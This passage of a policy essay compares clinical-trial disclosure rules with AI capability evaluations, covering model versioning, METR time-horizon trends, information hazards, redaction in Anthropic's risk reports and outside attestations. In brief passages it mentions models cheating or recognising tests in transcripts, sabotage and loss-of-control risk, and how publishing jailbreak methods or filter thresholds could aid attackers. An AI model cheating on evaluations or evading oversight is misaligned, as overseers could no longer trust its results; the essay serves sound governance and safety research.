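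CONSORT and its companion for trial plans, SPIRIT, both have versions for AI. These assume medical uses and a product that stays the same throughout the trial. The reporting standard STREAM covers automatic tests in chemistry and biology, but in an appendix McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice on uplift studies as well. They want evaluators to report:

- how they recruited participants and what counted as a "novice";
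- what the study had enough power to show;
- which models participants used, and whether the safeguards were on;
- how much training in AI participants had;
- what the evaluators did to stop the control group from using AI.

They would let evaluators leave out task details that could help an attacker.

### What remains difficult

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than a tenth of the $20 million that the physician's essay gives for a late-stage drug trial. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people worked on the trial for over a year.

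Time is a bigger problem, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests, which developers can repeat for every model, are still reliable. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would be little use for a model that anyone can download and keep.

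Control groups are also becoming harder to form. A patient in a drug trial usually cannot get the experimental drug elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four members of the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for study help, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. *Cyborg evals* quotes a METR survey from February 2026 in which 30 to 50 percent of software developers had withheld some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The essay proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next one. Medical researchers already do something similar when it would be wrong to leave patients untreated, comparing a new drug with the best existing one.

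That design would measure what a new model adds, which helps in deciding whether to release it, but it could also hide a slow build-up of risk. If each of five generations raised the success rate by 30 percent, every trial would show a modest gain, but the final rate would be about 3.7 times the original (1.3^5). Each report would therefore also need to compare the new model with a fixed baseline.

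Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems that their interviewees described by how far each one is peculiar to AI language models.

| How far the problem is peculiar to AI | Problems |
|---|---|
| Familiar from other trials, and the usual remedies mostly work | Choosing realistic tasks; recruiting the right people; documenting the study; applying the results to later models |
| Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control group; differences in skill with AI; AI use spreading to the control group; participants' expectations |
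| Peculiar to AI | The model changes during the trial |

Only one of the nine problems, that the model can change during a study, has no close precedent in other trials. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and researchers could no longer get the earlier version. In the trial with 153 novices, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. A drug company could not improve its pill halfway through a trial and treat the results as a test of one product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises researchers to fix the model version throughout a study.

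Naming outcomes in advance, a serious difficulty for hacking tests, is hardly a problem in an uplift trial, because the difficulty comes from open-ended searching for what a model can do rather than from AI itself. The adversarial difference is smaller but remains, because students stand in for attackers who may be more determined or choose another route. Frequent model changes and easy access to the treatment are problems that come from AI itself, and would complicate even the best-designed trial. A legislature could apply medicine's registration and results rules to uplift trials now, add a duty to state which model versions participants used and when, and write different rules for red-teaming.

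## How quickly capability findings go out of date

A trial of a blood-pressure tablet can guide doctors for decades because the molecule and dose stay the same and patients' bodies change little. If the tablet lowered systolic pressure by nine millimetres of mercury in 2010, it probably does about the same today.

A finding about an AI model can lose much of its value in a few months. Trial results also go out of date, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, viruses mutate, and ordinary care improves, as heart care did between the older and newer trials that Kaplan and Irvin compared. But this usually takes years, and the drug itself stays the same, so a sponsor can take a year to report and still tell doctors something useful.

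### What counts as the same model

The core of an AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way, and may test one but release a later one. The product that people use also includes filters against dangerous requests, the tools the model can operate, and a limit on how long it may work. A company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

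Safeguards can differ between groups of users on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for some contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A test of the model with its filters on would have been accurate for the public but not for those contractors.

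A capability finding is about a particular combination of weights, safeguards, tools and running time. If a report gives only the model's name, readers cannot tell whether the finding still applies to what they are using.

### Three ways a finding goes out of date

Suppose a developer reports in March that its model broke into thirteen of the twenty practice machines, two short of the danger threshold. Any of the following could make that report outdated.

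| What happens | Example | Effect on the March report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alters the model | In May, further training raises the score to sixteen | It no longer describes the product on sale |
| People use the same model better | In June, a researcher publishes a free tool that gets the unaltered model into seventeen machines | Its rule-out claim is wrong |
| A newer model replaces it | In July, the developer's next model enters nineteen | It is still accurate, but about a model that matters less |

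The free tool is the hardest case for a disclosure law, because the developer has done nothing that could trigger a new report. Anthropic's early practice dealt with part of this problem. According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company retested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

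A finding that a model has a dangerous capability stays valid longer than a finding that it lacks one. The March model can still enter the same thirteen machines, but the claim that it cannot enter fifteen holds only until someone finds a better method.

Changes to the tests and thresholds can also make old and new reports hard to compare. When METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones, its estimates for some existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The May version revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and a revision like that could put an unchanged model on the other side of the threshold.

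### Reporting deadlines and METR's trend

One way to judge a reporting deadline is by how far AI advances before the deadline arrives. METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of this. Like the AISI horizons for hacking, it measures tasks by how long they take people, but it uses a 50 percent success rate instead of 80 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers give a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

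Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a horizon of *H*₀ would grow after *t* months to

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/3.6)

The horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which multiplies it by ten. Over three years, it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by about a thousand (2^10 = 1,024).

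Suppose the best model can do two-hour tasks when a developer tests it. If the developer took the full year that Part 11 allows to report the results, the best models would be doing 20-hour tasks by the time they came out. If it took the roughly three years that a sponsor can get for a new drug, they would be doing tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend will continue for another three years, and nobody knows whether it will.

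The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, especially over three years:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's earlier estimate) | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4.0 months (about 10 percent slower than now) | 8 times | 500 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 3.2 months (about 10 percent faster than now) | 13 times | 2,400 times |

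*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so 10 percent is a reasonable margin of error to consider. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

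The trend could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis that put growth at about tenfold a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Progress might also speed up as AI does more of the research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

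#### What a longer horizon means for danger

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold longer horizon therefore does not mean ten times the danger. The relationship between task length and difficulty is steadier above 30 minutes, where today's leading models are, so the uneven difficulty affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

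METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google report for AI use inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

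Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The deadline calculation therefore fits hacking better than laboratory biology. Even for biology, a year is long compared with the gap between models, so a developer that took the full year to report would often be reporting on a model it had already replaced.

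#### An expiry date for a rule-out claim

The formula can also give a rough expiry date for a finding. If the danger threshold is an 8-hour task and the best model can do 2-hour tasks, two doublings, or about seven months, would close the gap. A developer could publish this date with its result and say when it will next test. The date would apply to new models from any developer that keeps up with the trend. An existing model could cross the threshold sooner if someone found a better way to use it.

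### How far academic studies lag behind

Academic research on AI shows the effect of slow publication. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited studies that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields. A search of the OpenAlex database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 candidates. An AI model screened their titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named model.

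They then compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable public model at the time of testing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's 7.9-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

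The size of the gap depends on a guess about when the tests took place, because only 18 percent of the papers that the researchers could read in full gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year instead, and rose to 14.84 if they assumed the day of publication. The 14.84 figure is roughly how far behind the paper was when readers first saw it. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52. The gap was positive under every assumption, but it could be much smaller than the headline figure.

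An old result may still hold for newer models, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies to check. Their audit is also weak evidence about AI companies, which usually test their own latest models.

Its findings about missing details apply more widely. Of the papers available in full that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21 percent reported whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so readers can easily miss that the evidence came from one old model.

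In one example from the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent on a set of programming tasks at high settings. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, such as older models, less reasoning and no tools, would together lower the score to 9.9 percent. They measured only three of the nine steps directly, and each of those involved a change of model, so the example is only a rough guide. Still, a reader who saw "AI solves 10 percent of programming tasks" without the settings could not tell that a better set-up might solve most of them.

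One proposed checklist has 13 items, but its proposers estimate that a paper could usually cover the three most important in about two sentences. These are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. A model report should also give the date of testing.

### When a developer should report again

SB 53 avoids a one-year wait because its summaries are due by the time a new or substantially modified model is released. But each company decides which changes are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so, so two companies could treat the same update differently.

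A company that changes how it makes an approved drug needs the FDA's approval before making a major change, must notify the agency of a moderate one, and can list a minor one in its annual report. An AI law could sort model updates in a similar way. For instance, further training that might add dangerous abilities would require new tests, while a change to the model's writing style would only need an entry in a public log.

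Neither of SB 53's triggers covers the free tool in the June example. Periodic reports could, because they come due even if the developer has changed nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes its risk reports as accounts of its models' safety "at the time of publication". They appear every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish, between reports, a discussion of how a "significantly more capable" model affected the risks, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. Anthropic has since revised its rules on these interim updates.

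Frequent reporting leaves less time for careful testing. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". At the current rate, horizons would grow about 1.8 times in three months and 3.2 times in six. A careful test every six months is probably still better than a hasty one every three, because poor elicitation can understate a model's horizon by more than horizons grow in the extra three months. AISI raised the estimated horizon of the best models about sevenfold just by using larger token budgets.

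A developer could also run a small set of tests often and the full set less often. METR says its time-horizon tests take at least one to two weeks per model, including checks for cheating. That is fast enough to test a few models every quarter, although METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

#### Models in use inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the developer published its first findings only at release, after six months of internal use, public knowledge would lag by about a threefold increase in horizon. By then, the model might also have helped build its successor.

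Anthropic's August report shows that a company can disclose some information about unreleased models. It covered two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), staff were already using the more capable one heavily. The report also has a section on Anthropic's review process before internal deployment.

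Making internal use a trigger for publication calls for caution, because the model may still be changing and competitors could learn from an early report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

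A law could require the developer to report privately to the state when it first gives a model to a large part of its staff, and to publish a summary in its next periodic report. SB 53 already requires private summaries of the risks from internal use, so the main addition would be the public summary. As in medicine, the developer would have to publish it whether or not the product went on sale.

### The value of old findings

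A duty to publish results is worth having even though they go out of date quickly, because nobody could estimate a doubling time without measurements of old models. The study of mid-2025 models with 153 novices is useful in the same way, because a later trial with the same tasks could show whether newer models help people more.

Old results also let readers check forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative. But the highest figure that Kinniment and colleagues gave for a public model in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The comparison is rough because they used new, harder tasks, and the 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain, with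 a range of 5 to 66 hours. Even so, the published figures let readers question both the forecast and the later doubts about it.

The case for keeping old findings is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have saved. An attacker may still be using an open-weight model years after its developer has replaced it. Open-weight models are also the closest AI equivalent to a drug with a fixed molecule, since an outsider can run the same weights again and check the original result.

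A late finding is worth publishing, but it shouldn't count as current evidence of safety. A legislature could set a short deadline for the first summary and a longer one for the full data, and hold developers to both.

### Watching a drug after approval

Medicine keeps safety findings up to date through post-market surveillance, in which companies and regulators look for side effects after a drug goes on sale. American companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. They also file safety reports every quarter for the first three years after approval and usually once a year after that.

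A drug stays the same after its trials, but far more people take it once it is approved, often for longer and alongside other medicines, so doctors may only then see the first cases of a rare side effect. Similarly, an AI model can stay the same while people find new ways to use it.

Drug companies can report less often as a drug ages because evidence about the same product keeps accumulating. That schedule would suit an AI model poorly because attack tools keep improving. A model that was safe to release in its first year may be more dangerous in its third if people can still access it.

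Surveillance also depends on people coming forward. Patients who fall ill usually tell a doctor, but someone who gets help from a model with a weapon will try to hide it. A developer can search the records of a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did after its hacking tests went wrong. It has no such records for copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's machines, so surveillance has to rely more on repeated testing.

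The closest medical precedent for mandatory retesting is in the 2007 act that expanded trial reporting. The act also allowed the FDA to order a company to study an approved drug again if new safety information emerges. An AI law could likewise require a developer to retest a model when someone publishes a much better way of using it, including an open-weight model that the developer no longer offers itself.

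## When publishing a finding could help someone misuse the model

A researcher who publishes a better way of using a model tells both the developer and attackers about it. A developer that publishes its own tests has the same problem. If it describes exactly how its testers got a model to plan an attack, a reader can do the same.

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2011 paper. A recipe for a toxin is one example, because a more accurate recipe is more dangerous.

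An attention hazard is the risk that someone dangerous will notice a fact that is already public. Suppose an obscure journal published a recipe thirty years ago. A model report that named the article as the one that most worried the testers would reveal no new chemistry, but it could save an attacker months of reading.

The harm from publishing depends on what attackers would have found out anyway. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if it were easy, but only 2 of them would spend 400 hours looking for a way around its safeguards. If they learned that a way exists, a few more might look for it. If the method were published, the number of people able to misuse the model could rise from 2 to 100.

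### How much detail to publish

Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model gets 150 right, and the model gets 130. The developer could publish anything from the promise to the exact prompts. The table starts with the item that is safest to publish.

| What the developer could publish | Help to an attacker | Use to a reader |
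|---|---|---|
| The threshold (150 of 200) | Almost none | Shows what the developer promised |
| The verdict ("below the threshold") | Little | Gives the conclusion, but no way to check it |
| The score (130 of 200) | Little, unless broken down by topic | Lets the reader check the verdict against the threshold |
| Sample tasks | Some, if they show which steps are hardest | Shows whether the test measures the right thing |
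| Transcripts of the model's answers | High if the answers are correct and dangerous | Shows refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test |
| The full elicitation method | High if outsiders can use it on the same model | Lets specialists repeat the test |

A danger threshold describes the developer's own policy, so publishing it reveals almost nothing that attackers could use. But publishing a safety filter's trigger level, which is how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it, would tell attackers how far they can go.

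A verdict that a model is dangerous could attract attackers, but they can already try any released model themselves, and companies already advertise how good their models are at science. If the model is unreleased, the verdict might interest a spy agency capable of stealing the weights, but such an agency would probably want them anyway.

The total score gives an attacker little beyond the verdict, but a breakdown by topic could be more useful. If a model did well on DNA assembly and badly on growing cells, an attacker would know to use the model for the first job and a person for the second. The paper on the trial with 153 novices includes a breakdown of this sort, published after the trial's advisory board had weighed the risks.

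Sample questions can show an attacker where specialists expect beginners to fail. Publishing them also spoils the test, because later models may learn the answers in training, so developers have a reason to keep questions private even apart from misuse. But when questions are private, outsiders cannot follow changes to a test unless the developer documents them. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned the multiple-choice questions in a published biology test into open-ended ones. STREAM, their reporting standard, asks for one example question with a response. A developer could provide a question it no longer uses, or a harmless one of similar difficulty.

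The risk of publishing transcripts varies by subject. Transcripts from the network of twenty practice machines would show a model exploiting flaws that the engineers had planted and that anyone could look up. In virology, a correct answer may contain knowledge the developer wants to keep from attackers, though a wrong answer is usually much safer to publish.

The risk of publishing an elicitation method depends on who can access the model. If a jailbreak works on a public chatbot, anyone who reads about it can use it. But developers often test a version without refusal training. If the model runs only on the company's computers, outsiders can't obtain that version, so reporting that testers used it gives an attacker very little. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the refusals and copy the rest of the method.

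The safer items provide most of the value for accountability. A reader can use the threshold, the score, the number of attempts and a short account of the testers' effort to check whether the developer kept its promise, calculate an upper bound such as 3/*n*, and notice if the test was very small. The exact prompts matter mainly to specialists who want to repeat the work. Readers can't judge from the safer items whether the 200 questions were good, so somebody outside the company has to look at the questions.

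The risk of publishing also depends on the result. If a developer claims that its model cannot help make a weapon, the transcripts should mostly show the model failing, and an attacker gains little from reading them. So developers have the weakest safety excuse for withholding evidence when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is when they most want the public to trust them. Some risk remains, because a method that failed on one model might work on a more capable one.

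### Secrecy in clinical trials

Clinical trial sponsors redact documents to protect patients' privacy and their own commercial secrets. The results themselves are rarely dangerous. Knowing that a tablet lowers systolic pressure by nine millimetres of mercury doesn't help anyone hurt a patient. The leaflet in the box already lists much the same side effects as the trial results, so publishing those results gives a poisoner little new information.

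In medicine, secrecy has been more dangerous than publication. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose manufacturer, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug came off the market. Many patients ran a higher risk of heart disease in the meantime.

Some of trial law would still be useful for dangerous findings. For example, NIH holds back device registrations until the FDA has approved or cleared the device. The delay protects commercial plans, but a government could use the same arrangement for tests of dangerous capabilities, which would be filed right away and published later.

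Clinical trial rules also allow a national security waiver, which only the government can grant. Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. Who decides that a hazard exists will matter a good deal if information hazards become a common reason for secrecy in AI.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biology does have a case where the results themselves were dangerous. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

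The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions (the "verdict" in the table) and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work (the "method"). Fouchier had already described his result at a conference that September, so it was too late to keep the verdict secret.

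Flu researchers objected that they needed the details. Health officials who knew which mutations to look for might spot a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people. The US government proposed sharing the full papers with scientists who had a good reason to see them. But no system for this existed, and export-control and public-records laws made one hard to set up. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

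The advisory board looked at revised versions in March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had been published by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this type of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year.

This case resembles a dangerous-capability finding much more than a blood-pressure trial does. The method was the most hazardous part, people who wanted to defend against the threat had a real use for it, and reasonable experts disagreed about what to publish. Nobody had settled that question before the experiments began, so the argument started after the papers were written. In March 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to look for such risks in the research they pay for, which at least means the question comes up earlier.

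Unlike the flu researchers, AI developers already have organisations that can receive the sensitive details, such as AISI and METR. But these organisations get the details only if the developer agrees to share them.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Computer security researchers publish dangerous findings through a routine called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install the patch. If not, the team publishes anyway, and the threat of publication stops makers from ignoring the problem.

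Fixing a problem before disclosing it suits gaps in a developer's safeguards, such as the one that gave some of Anthropic's contractors access without bioweapon filters. If Anthropic had disclosed the gap in 2025, those contractors would have learned that their access was unfiltered. Constantin reports that the gap was closed in April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it that August.

Warning the developer and waiting for a fix before publishing works less well for jailbreaks. A developer can train its model to resist a particular jailbreak, but a reworded version may still work, and the original may also work on another company's model. A researcher would therefore need to warn several companies and wait for all of them.

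A dangerous capability often has no patch. If a model can explain how to make a toxin, the developer can try to block the answer, but has no reliable way to remove the underlying information without damaging the model's other abilities. The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the method after 90 days would therefore be about as dangerous as publishing it on the first day.

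Delaying publication makes sense only if somebody uses the time to build a defence. If a model has found flaws in widely used software, the owners can fix them. If it can help people order dangerous DNA, the companies that make DNA can improve their screening. A disclosure law could let a developer delay publication while someone builds a named defence, and set a final date for publication in case the defence is never finished. If no defence is expected, the developer could keep the method private for as long as it stays dangerous and publish everything else.

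Dangerous capabilities also differ from software flaws in who finds them. Project Zero can put pressure on a company because it will publish whether or not that company agrees. The developer's own staff or testers under contract to it find most dangerous capabilities, and they usually can't publish without its agreement. Without an outsider to set a deadline for publication, the law would have to set one.

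### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic redacts its risk reports under published rules. The version that applied to the August 2026 report is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised on July 8. The policy allows redactions to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and people's privacy. Anthropic can add other reasons. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

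At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions and can object if the public version misleads. Outside review is required only if both the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) or its executives decide whether the redactions are that important.

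Under the first condition, Anthropic could remove most of the evidence about biological weapons from a report without needing an outside review, unless a model had also crossed the threshold for AI research. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August report. He views that report favourably on the assumption that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

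In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It also redacted commercially sensitive text when it thought the public would gain too little from it. METR saw all the redacted text and was free to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR (2026) later reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also concerned Anthropic's operational security. It judged that disclosing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to what the public knew about the risk.

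Five redactions are a small sample, and a report on biological weapons would probably have more redactions for public safety. Still, Anthropic withheld most of the redacted material for commercial reasons. A legislature can accept information hazards as a reason for redaction without accepting commercial secrecy on the same terms.

### METR's redacted assessment

Redaction mattered far more in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic supplied METR with test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

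METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests are, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. From this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

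METR's own conclusion, a roughly twofold speed-up, also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, conceded the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

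Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast could treat details that would help other laboratories speed up as an information hazard, because publishing them would make the danger worse. But keeping them secret also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one was decisive.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If lawmakers kept it confidential, they could weigh the evidence without competitors seeing it.

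### How secrecy can hide weak evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so an evaluator adds little by simply approving them. Cotra accepts that readers have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

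One of Cotra's reasons for publishing is that competitors can learn from it, which is usually given as a reason not to publish. Researchers at AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally risky. A company that withholds how it monitors its models may therefore be keeping a useful safety method from everyone else. Publication also helps expose bad evaluators. If evaluators had to show their evidence, a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

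Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it described its methods publicly but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra's essay is also about losing control of AI rather than about weapons, and evidence that a model disobeys its developer rarely gives an attacker usable instructions. The essay's argument is much weaker for the virology transcripts.

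Two of Anthropic's reports support Cotra's concern. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

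In an updated version of the review, METR (2026) also listed non-public material it had used, although that section of Anthropic's report had no specific redactions for it to assess. Readers can see from a redaction that something is missing, but they have no such sign when a company leaves evidence out of its report entirely.

The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. That doubt mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models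 had already crossed the threshold.

That sentence about plausibility probably would not have helped an attacker, or even a competitor. The public would have learned from it that Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed the company's own threshold. A disclosure law could require a developer's public conclusion to express as much uncertainty as its private one, whatever else the developer redacts.

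### What an attestation can establish

An attestation is a signed statement by an independent party that it has seen evidence withheld from the public. It is a compromise between publishing a dangerous detail and asking readers to trust the developer. Under STREAM, the developer leaves the detail out of its model report, shows it to an outside body such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues mark the items most likely to need an attestation, and allow one for other items when the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

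An outside reviewer could confirm that the virology test's 200 questions deal with the right laboratory work, that the grading was fair and that the model got 130 right. The reviewer could also check that each redacted passage contains what the developer says it does. These checks would answer the main question that the safer items leave open.

The value of an attestation depends on how the reviewer checked. Suppose the testers on the practice network made 6,000 attempts, and a reviewer reads the logs of 300 chosen at random. If all 300 match the developer's account, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of false entries, or 60 logs. That is good enough for an average score. But a single success that the developer left out of its account can make a rule-out claim false, and a sample of 300 has only a 5 percent chance of including that log. The reviewer would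 need to search all 6,000, probably with software.

Even a thorough check of the logs leaves several things uncertain:

- The developer may have run other tests and not mentioned them. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.
- Better testers might have got more out of the model. To find out, the reviewer would have to test it, which takes far more time and access than reading logs.
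- The reviewer may be too friendly to the developer. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and favours those who do not depend on AI companies for their success, but Anthropic still does the choosing, subject to the trust's approval.

If METR had published only one line agreeing with Anthropic's February conclusion, readers would not have learned that METR found the evidence inadequate. In an attestation, the reviewer should therefore state separately whether they accept the conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

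It should also state how thorough the review was. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of the August report as "relatively lightweight" and disclose that they made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering their conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so. The second arrangement deserves more weight because Anthropic could not remove an unwelcome finding without METR being free to disclose the redaction.

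### What the gaps in a register reveal

A public register of tests might point people to dangerous research even if it contained no dangerous details. The LessWrong post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes two ways this could happen. If researchers keep hazardous projects off the register, a novice could look for the gaps to learn what to work on. If researchers register a project and then publish nothing, people may guess they found something dangerous.

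The post concedes that the first version may prove too much, since it would also count against any clear overview of a field. That version matters less for capability evaluations. Developers are already known to test for biological weapons and hacking, so an entry such as "virology, 200 questions" would give an attacker almost no new information. Developers could describe sensitive tests in these broad terms and keep the detailed plan private.

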